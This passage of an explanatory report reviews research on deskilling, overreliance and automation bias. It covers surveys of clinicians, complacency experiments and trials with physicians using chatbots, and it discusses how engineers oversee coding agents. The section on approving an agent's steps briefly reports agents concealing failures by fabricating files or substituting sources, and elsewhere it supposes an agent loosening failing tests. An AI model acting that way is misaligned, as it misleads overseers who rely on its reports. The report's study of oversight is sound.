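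People's written answers are better evidence of what they understand. Fifty-five of the 319 people said they skipped critical thinking because a task was trivial, such as writing a social media post. Fifty-eight described obstacles to checking the AI's answer, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Both groups might accept an answer without checking it, but only the second reported being unable to judge it.

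### Worry about losing skills

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in a US survey are worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The same percentages appear in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), where the published question is "How concerned are you about deskilling?" Ipsos, a polling firm, surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses over four days in March 2026. Answers to the deskilling question don't show whether respondents have lost any skill themselves or expect to, since a doctor could be concerned because of what she sees in her students.

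Ipsos found that 74% of clinicians and 68% of the 254 patients it surveyed were concerned about deskilling. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so they must have been concerned about other people's, and many of the clinicians may have been too. In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source, so at least 47% must have been both concerned about deskilling and confident in their own judgement.

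The meaning of "deskilling" is also uncertain. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the report defines it as an over-reliance on AI tools that decreases skills and the ability to identify inaccuracies. This definition combines reliance with loss of skill, so if respondents saw it, a nurse who thinks her colleagues use AI too much would have had to give the same answer as one who can no longer calculate a dose.

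With samples of this size, small differences between the percentages, such as the seven-point gap between doctors and nurses, could easily be chance. Pennic (2026), in *Wolters Kluwer Report*, reports that 53% of nurses feared that over-reliance could erode clinical decision-making, citing a report that Wolters Kluwer released in January. The wording is different, so the two figures don't show that worry grew. The company also sells UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians use to check answers, so it benefits if they distrust unverified AI.

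Worry about losing a skill can help an employer decide which skills to test first, but it is weak evidence of loss, because a person who has lost a skill may not notice and a person who worries may practise more. Questions about events would be more useful, such as when a doctor last made a certain kind of diagnosis without AI, though her answer would still describe her practice and not her skill. A single survey also can't show decline. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) that early AI studies report associations at one point in time and short-term differences on particular tasks, which don't establish a lasting decline after the AI is removed.

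### Staff who no longer read the code

Some employees of AI companies have described losing touch with their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes several of them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what another had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee said that there were days when everything broke and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That remark comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026.

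These people are more believable because they know the work at first hand and what they admit is mildly embarrassing. But a few volunteered remarks can't show how common the experience is. Bodkin and colleagues chose remarks to support a proposal for audits, and Selsam made his in a statement about the risks of AI. Other staff describe keeping more control. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that he wouldn't let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing".

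The remarks also describe different losses. Selsam and roon talk about not reading code, which is a form of reliance, while the Anthropic employee talks about not understanding what happened. People can use AI heavily because they are trying to understand something. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, their most common uses of Claude were fixing errors in code and learning about the codebase. The survey didn't measure how much of what they learned they could use without Claude during an outage.

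### The illusion of explanatory depth

The engineer from the refund service would probably say that she understands it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people tend to rate their understanding of something lower once they have to explain how it works. They taught students a seven-point scale of understanding and had them rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of these devices work and rated themselves again. They rated themselves a third time after answering a question that depends on the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

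The ratings dropped after the explanation and stayed below their original level. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller or absent for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as recipes, and the plots of films, so having to answer questions doesn't simply make people more modest. One reason they suggested for the illusion is that people can work out a lot about a device while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory.

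*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports experiments in which people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects. They seemed to count information they could look up as part of their own knowledge. An engineer who can ask an agent about any file has even more help of this kind than someone searching the web.

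A company could run the same procedure on the refund service in half an hour. The engineer would rate her understanding of how the service handles unanswered requests, write down what happens step by step, and rate herself again. Any drop in her rating would measure her overconfidence rather than her understanding, since a colleague who knows nothing about the service and says so would show no drop. Her written explanation is better evidence of what she understands, if someone who knows the code marks it. The illusion existed long before AI agents, so a company that wants to attribute it to agents needs a comparison with people who use them less.

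### Judging work done with AI

People also misjudge how well they do with AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people answer 20 logical reasoning questions from a law-school admission test while using ChatGPT. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, so teaching people about AI may not make them better judges of it.

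*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error about speed. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks, which 16 developers did in software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The experiment is still a reason to distrust developers' estimates of what AI does for them.

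Neither experiment shows that anyone lost a skill. The test-takers might have overestimated their scores just as much on a test they took alone, and the developers may have misjudged only how long their work took. But a person who can't tell how well she and the AI are doing together will have trouble noticing when her own contribution shrinks, so her manager can't rely on asking her about it.

### Explaining and debugging code

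Programming teachers have long tested understanding by showing students a short piece of code and asking them to explain in plain English what it does. A good marking scheme gives most credit for stating the code's purpose ("it checks whether the list is in order") and less for describing each line correctly, because a student can describe every line without seeing what the lines do together. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen questioned beginners about programs they had just submitted. AI assistants were not yet in common use, but about a third of the students struggled to explain their own code. So if a company finds today that a third of its junior staff can't explain their changes, that alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

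Someone can also give a good explanation by guessing. Programmers name functions after what they do, and agents write long comments, so an engineer who had never seen the refund service could describe much of it by reading the names and comments aloud. A better question is one that can't be answered from the names, such as what happens if the bank pays a refund but its reply takes eleven seconds. Someone who knows about the ten-second queue will see that the customer might be paid twice.

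In a debugging test, the examiner plants a fault and records whether the engineer finds it, how long she takes and whether her repair works. This is closer to what she would do in an outage. Shen and Tamkin also included debugging questions in the quiz they gave developers after a coding task. But an engineer can repair a service by trying changes until the tests pass. If a service pays refunds twice because a queue is resending requests, she might block any second refund for the same order without finding the problem in the queue. If the examiner scores only whether the service works again, she would pass. It helps to ask her for the cause, and to plant a second fault that has the same cause but looks different.

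Engineers can also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to their understanding. One who understands the service perfectly may lose ten minutes to an unfamiliar logging tool. Giving engineers an unscored practice fault first would reduce that problem.

### Freezing a simulation

An engineer in an outage needs to know what the service is doing now as well as how it was built. In the 1980s Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on fighter cockpits, developed a test of how well people know what is happening now, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. It covers three levels of situation awareness: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. While the participant works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes it at moments she can't predict, blanks the screens and asks her questions at each level. The experimenter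 then compares her answers with the simulator's record. A numerical answer, such as an altitude, counts as right if it falls within a set margin.

In a simulated refund outage, the experimenter might ask a participant how many requests are waiting, why the number is rising while the bank's systems are working normally, and how many customers will have been paid twice in five minutes' time if nobody acts. The participant could answer the first question by remembering a number from the screen. She could often answer the third by extending a line on a graph, so it tests understanding only if the trend is about to change, for example because the queue is nearly full. The second question is the hardest to answer without a mental model of the service.

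Tests of different levels of understanding can give different results. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of automation. Under full automation, people knew the facts about as well as people working manually, but understood their meaning less well. They also took longer to decide after the automation failed. A test of the facts alone would not have detected the loss of understanding.

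Blanking the screens makes this partly a test of memory. An experienced engineer may not bother to remember the queue's length because she knows which dashboard shows it. Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the displays on and measures how quickly people answer, so knowing where to look improves their scores. With either method, participants soon learn what the experimenter asks about and may start watching those things more closely than they would at work.

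### Predicting what the AI will do

None of this tests whether the engineer understands the agent. To test that, an experimenter can show her some tasks she hasn't seen the agent attempt, ask what it will do with each one, and compare her predictions with what it does. If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, she can estimate how often it will, for example, loosen a failing test instead of fixing the code.

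The percentage of correct predictions is misleading when the AI is usually right. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks. A colleague who knows nothing about the agent and always predicts success will score 90%. An engineer who predicts 7 of the 10 failures and wrongly predicts failure on 3 of the other tasks will score 94%. If each of them predicted successes and failures as accurately on a test where the agent fails half the tasks, the colleague would score 50% and the engineer about 83%. The second test shows the engineer's knowledge much more clearly, although in practice the agent fails on far fewer than half of its tasks.

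Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a prediction test with the kind of decision the AI was meant to help with. In one experiment, 183 people looked at 24 pictures of food and predicted whether a simulated AI would say the fat content was above a certain percentage. They saw the true fat content, so they needed no knowledge of nutrition. In the other, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Some explanations showed similar plates of food, while others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right 75% of the time.

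| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

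People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the version that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the version that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, the people making their own decisions were right 15 points less often with the ingredient version. They still rated their understanding of the two versions about equally.

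The prediction scores were the same for both explanations, so they, too, failed to indicate that one would help people catch more errors. They were also low, given that anyone could have scored about 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting the true answer.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal in trust and preference is fairly well supported. The evidence against prediction tests is weaker, because different people did the two tasks and each person who made decisions saw only about three AI errors with each kind of explanation. Crowd workers who spend ten minutes with a simulated food classifier also have less chance to learn how it behaves than an engineer has with an agent they use all year.

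They argue that the mismatch arises because a prediction test forces people to attend to the AI, whereas people making real decisions can accept its recommendation to save effort. In terms of the earlier reviewer model, the prediction test comes closer to measuring *u* (recognising errors), while everyday results also depend on *k* (checking for them).

Asking people to think aloud can change how much attention they pay. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through the real decisions, 8 preferred the version that showed similar plates, which people in the prediction test had also preferred. Lee and colleagues suggest think-aloud studies to address the weaknesses of their survey. Such studies may show what workers can consider, but they could overstate how much workers consider when nobody is listening.

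A larger set of experiments found a sharper difference between predicting a model's output and using it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better than others did. But they were no better at following its estimates when doing so would have helped, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The visible details may have distracted them from what was odd about the apartment. People need knowledge of apartments, not just of the model, to judge whether its estimate is sensible.

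More recent work with language models supports the warning about subjective ratings. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had learned nothing new about the questions' subjects, so a rise in such scores may come from clearer wording rather than greater understanding.

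## Experiments on how closely people check automation

People who know an automated system well can still miss its mistakes if they aren't watching it. Psychologists began to measure how closely people watch by putting them in a simulated cockpit with automation that sometimes failed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

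They ran two experiments with 40 people, who spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. People kept the aircraft on course by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in other systems. They also had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it caught) was constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

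After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four in five for people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

So people could recognise a failure when they were watching for it. Those who also had to fly the aircraft probably missed failures because their attention was elsewhere, so they checked the automation less but understood it just as well. Oddly, people missed failures even when the automated routine was consistently unreliable, which trust in a good machine would not explain. Perhaps they checked more when its reliability varied because the changes reminded them that it could fail.

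### What a perfect monitor would miss

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. However well a person with several tasks divides her attention, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something breaks. If a malfunction shows on the screen for ten seconds and her other tasks leave time for one glance every thirty seconds, she will catch only one malfunction in three, even if she monitors as well as possible. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

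They count a person as complacent only if she checks less than an optimal monitor would. The results from the people whose routine kept changing partly answer the objection. These people had the same screens and the same other tasks but caught more, so a third was not the most that anyone could catch. Whether the others should have caught more depends on how much the extra glances would have worsened their flying.

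For the engineer who reviews an agent's changes to the refund service, we can write down a simple version of the optimum. As before, *q* is the share of changes that are wrong and *u* the share of errors she recognises when she checks. Let *L* be the harm an error would do and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *u* × *L* > *c*

If 2% of an agent's changes are wrong, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking each change recognises 60% of the errors, then checking saves time on average when a missed error would create more than about 14 hours of work. If the agent improves until only 0.2% of its changes are wrong, the threshold rises to about 139 hours.

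Under the formula, a reviewer who understands less has less reason to check, because her *u* is lower and she would probably miss the problem anyway. Someone who no longer understands the service well may therefore stop checking for a sensible reason. A measure of checking would show that she had stopped, but not that a loss of understanding was the cause.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the idea of an optimal monitor to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the strategy with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high divided their attention in a way that had a higher penalty. But they became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent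 with complacency, according to the paper.

The improvement is good evidence against the idea that people start out careful and then relax. It doesn't show that they checked enough, since people can improve steadily and still fall short of the best strategy. The result also depends on how heavily the model weighs outcomes such as a missed engine fault, which a passenger would presumably consider more serious than a student in a simulator does.

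Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) chose a task in which adequate checking is easier to define. They had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could verify a diagnosis by opening certain readings. The researchers compared the readings people opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis, so they could measure complacency even when the aid was right.

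People opened too few of the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked little, although complacency didn't always lead to that mistake. The measure is a good reply to the part of the objection about blaming people for missed signals, because it doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong. It doesn't fully answer the part about the optimal amount of checking, because complete verification is a strict standard, and a sensible person might skip a reading if opening it takes more effort than it is likely to save. The standard is also hard to apply to software, because nobody can list in advance everything an engineer must open to verify a 400-line change.

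The same experiment tested a remedy, which was to expose people to failures of the aid during training. They checked more afterwards, though still not always enough. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, found that people learn something quite narrow from such training. Of the 24 people trained, some saw the system miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen misses became less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults that the system hadn't flagged. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully and were no less likely to follow a wrong one. An engineer who has seen an agent overlook a bug may similarly watch for overlooked bugs but still believe its explanations of the bugs it finds.

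These results fit reasonably well with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. People who practice with a reliable system mostly learn that it works.

### What the measures miss

An experimenter most wants to know whether the person would have stopped the error, and she can find out by counting detected failures. But the count doesn't show whether someone missed a failure because they weren't paying attention or because they couldn't recognize it, unless she adds something such as sessions in which monitoring is the only task. It also provides no information while the automation is right.

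Counting the information people open is a closer measure of checking, but it shows only what reached the screen. An engineer can open every file in a change and scroll through them without paying attention. The count can also make a good reviewer look careless if she skips a file because she already knows what it does, such as how the queue handles a late reply from the bank.

Eye tracking can show where a person looked. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that a reader's acceptance of an AI's recommendation about a medical image doesn't reveal whether the reader returned to the image itself. If one radiologist agrees with the AI after studying the lung and another agrees after reading only the AI's caption, they write the same report, but their eye movements would differ. But people can look straight at a number without taking it in,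 much as Bainbridge's operators could write one down without noticing what it was.

Eye-tracking recordings can also be incomplete. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of computer prompts on chest X-rays, kept only cases in which the tracker had captured more than half of the reader's gaze in both sessions. The researchers had to discard more data from two of the three radiologists than from the third, especially from the second session. If people slump or look away as they tire, the missing recordings could be the most informative ones. The main analysis also covered only correct prompts, so it doesn't show how the radiologists checked wrong ones.

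Response time is much easier to record. An approval after four seconds is good evidence that nobody read a 400-line change, but an approval after ten minutes doesn't show that someone did, because the engineer may have been away from their desk. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise as the agent's work gets more complex. The second comparison is more useful, because experts get faster with practice but should still need longer for harder changes. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that all of this is workplace surveillance, and that people may work to satisfy the measure once they know about it.

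### Doctors given wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in the field, but notes that the experiment used no real AI and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

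*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a summer 2025 experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

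*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free LLM recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the bad advice didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the gap on the three flawed cases alone would be about twice as large.

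That gap could reflect the lack of correct advice as well as harm from automation bias, because the control group had correct advice on the same cases. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT completely, and so showed no automation bias, would still have scored below one who got good help. Separating the two effects requires a third group with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that had a baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below it. So wrong advice probably does real harm, but the size of the harm in the Pakistani trial is unknown.

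The trial also scored the quality of diagnoses, not how carefully physicians checked the recommendations. A physician who accepted a bad recommendation at a glance would lose the same marks as one who studied it and found it convincing. AI training clearly didn't make the physicians immune to bad recommendations. It may have helped, but the trial couldn't measure this because every participant had received the training.

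Doctors don't always defer to AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did well enough that physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

Evidence from real consultations is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with other doctors' notes. An automatic classifier could barely tell them apart, and the study found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors didn't directly adopt what the chatbot wrote, which seems too strong. The notes could look alike because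 the chatbot mostly suggested what doctors would have written anyway, and nobody planted errors to see whether the doctors would catch them.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people across three experiments reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some people worked without AI, for comparison, and others could ask an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

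People who had the assistant consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the assistant also made them more confident, even after its errors. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and let it override both their intuition and their reasoning.

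The experiments show convincingly that wrong answers from the assistant made people do worse than they would have done alone. "Minimal scrutiny" is more of an interpretation, because accuracy doesn't measure how closely people checked the answers. The puzzles are designed to make a wrong answer look right, so some people may have thought about the assistant's answer and still found it persuasive.

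Relying on the assistant could also have been a reasonable policy. If people kept gaining 25 points when it was right and losing 15 when it was wrong, they would do better with it than without it whenever it was right on more than 37.5% of the puzzles. Someone who consults a system that is nearly always right, on a question where an error does little harm, hasn't obviously lost anything she needs. The rise in confidence after wrong answers is more worrying, because people who feel sure are less likely to check the answer.

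Time pressure in the second experiment, and payments and feedback for each puzzle in the third, changed how well people did overall but did not remove the pattern. The experiments were too short to measure lasting loss, and a person who accepts a wrong answer to one puzzle may still solve the same kind of puzzle alone the next day.

### Approving an agent's steps

The doctors had one recommendation to consider per case. An agent working on the refund service might spend an hour reading files, running commands and editing code, regularly requesting permission. If it takes 150 steps in that hour and the engineer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, she needs 75 minutes to check them all. She may also have three other agents running.

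She can review a summary instead, but then she depends on the summary being accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file or quietly substituting another source for one they couldn't reach. They recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. They also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. That would reduce interruptions, but errors are also easier to miss in a larger batch.

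Their paper claims that the job is hard and that doing it makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Approval fatigue makes people careless about the prompts they review, and because the agent does the work, they get less practice at the thinking needed to judge it. Developers may then treat the careless approvals as signs of success and use them in training, which would favour agents whose output is easy to skim and approve.

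This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues collected no new data. The studies they cite measured various parts of the argument, some of them quite far from agents:

- Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are shortcuts in checking, and a developer who takes them may be perfectly able to do better.
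- People who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. They were writing and not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is a long way from the ability to catch an error.
- Developers have described approving an agent's work as stultifying. That is good evidence of boredom, and boredom makes inattention plausible.
- Research on older automation found losses of vigilance and situation awareness. It is the most relevant evidence about monitoring, but most of those systems did one narrow job.

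Mitchell and colleagues infer the rest, including the central claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, and they call the training loop "potential". To test the central claim, an employer could randomly assign some engineers to supervise agents and others to write code, then give both groups the same faulty changes to review after six months. The supervisors might do better, because they would have seen many more of the agents' mistakes.

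Approval fatigue would be easier to test. An experimenter could plant equally difficult errors early and late in a session, in random order, and check whether the engineer misses more of the late ones. A rising approval rate wouldn't be enough evidence, because the agent may have made fewer mistakes. If the engineer does miss more late errors, the experimenter could repeat the test after the engineer has had a night's sleep. A recovery would point to fatigue, while a lasting decline would suggest that the engineer had lost a habit or a skill.

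The closest measurements come from medical software. Ancker and colleagues (2017), whose work Mitchell and colleagues cite, found that the more automated reminders clinicians received during a visit, the less likely they were to accept one. But granting permission is the easy response for an overloaded engineer, whereas an overloaded doctor can more easily dismiss a warning. The two behaviors may share a cause, but we can't use the number of dismissed reminders to estimate how many dangerous actions an engineer would approve.

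Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail. The experiments with training suggest that people can adjust at least to the kinds of failure they have encountered.

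### Getting people to check more

Accountability seems to help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer problems that the automation hadn't flagged when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But if a manager judges the engineer by how many changes she gets through in a week, accountability gives her a reason to check less, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets for people who oversee agents.

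Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that tested designs that made users decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

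In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions in an annotation task, and required some of them to correct any error they flagged. That requirement made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An engineer has the same incentive to accept an agent's change if rejecting it means writing the change herself.

The most obvious drawback of forced checking is the time it takes. If a company makes the engineer spend ten minutes on each of 20 changes a day, checking takes her more than three hours. If 2% of the changes are wrong and she recognises 60% of the errors, she would catch about one error every four days. That may be worth the time for changes to payments, but it is hard to justify for the whole codebase. Forced checking also doesn't help her catch the errors she can't recognise.

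An approach that takes less effort is to direct attention to the cases that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw two cues. The first was a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks, and the second was a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

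That is a useful gain, although the interval also includes very small gains. It isn't clear that the physicians checked more. A red light may have prompted them to recheck the patient's symptoms, or they may have trusted the light over ChatGPT, replacing reliance on one AI with reliance on three. The trial scored their diagnostic reasoning, which could improve either way. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could include some cases in which all the models make the same mistake and the light is green.

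## Experiments that take the AI away

The physicians in those trials always had the AI's recommendation. To find out what people can do by themselves, researchers have to take the AI away. They usually assign people at random to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it.

Suppose the company that runs the refund service hires 40 engineers and lets half of them, chosen at random, use an agent during a month of training. At the end, all 40 trace the same planted faults without an agent. The company compares the groups on this test rather than on the repairs they made during the month, because one group's repairs would include the agent's work. It chooses the groups at random because people who choose to use an agent heavily may differ from the others to begin with.

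A group that scores lower on the final test may have learned less rather than lost skill. Suppose both groups could trace 40% of the faults on their first day, and a month later the engineers who trained without the agent trace 70% and those who trained with it trace 60%. The agent group improved by 20 points but learned less than it could have, which is a mild form of never-skilling. To show deskilling, the company would have to start with people who already trace 70%, give half of them an agent for months, and find that their scores fall while the others' hold steady.

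Few employers would agree to take AI away from their workers, so experimenters mostly recruit people who are learning something new. Fan (2026) finds in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that controlled studies mostly cover students and novices, while usage records mostly cover skilled workers and can't show what anyone learned. Lenharo describes a study closer to deskilling, in which endoscopists who had begun using AI found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before, but that study was observational.

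### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who wrote Python code at least once a week. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, could search the web, and was told to work as fast as possible. The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half also had a chat assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked.

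Then all 52 participants took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, tested debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), code reading (working out what a piece of code does) and understanding of the principles behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because they didn't want to penalise syntax errors that a web search would fix.

The developers who had used AI scored 17 percentage points lower (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). The *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.738 means that a typical AI user scored below about three-quarters of the other group. The *p* means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The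 paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, so the gap may be slightly smaller than 17.

AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.391). Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The average may slightly understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

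The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned to debug by fixing them. That is plausible, but the breakdown by question type was exploratory and the study did not randomize the errors developers encountered.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

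| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
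| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

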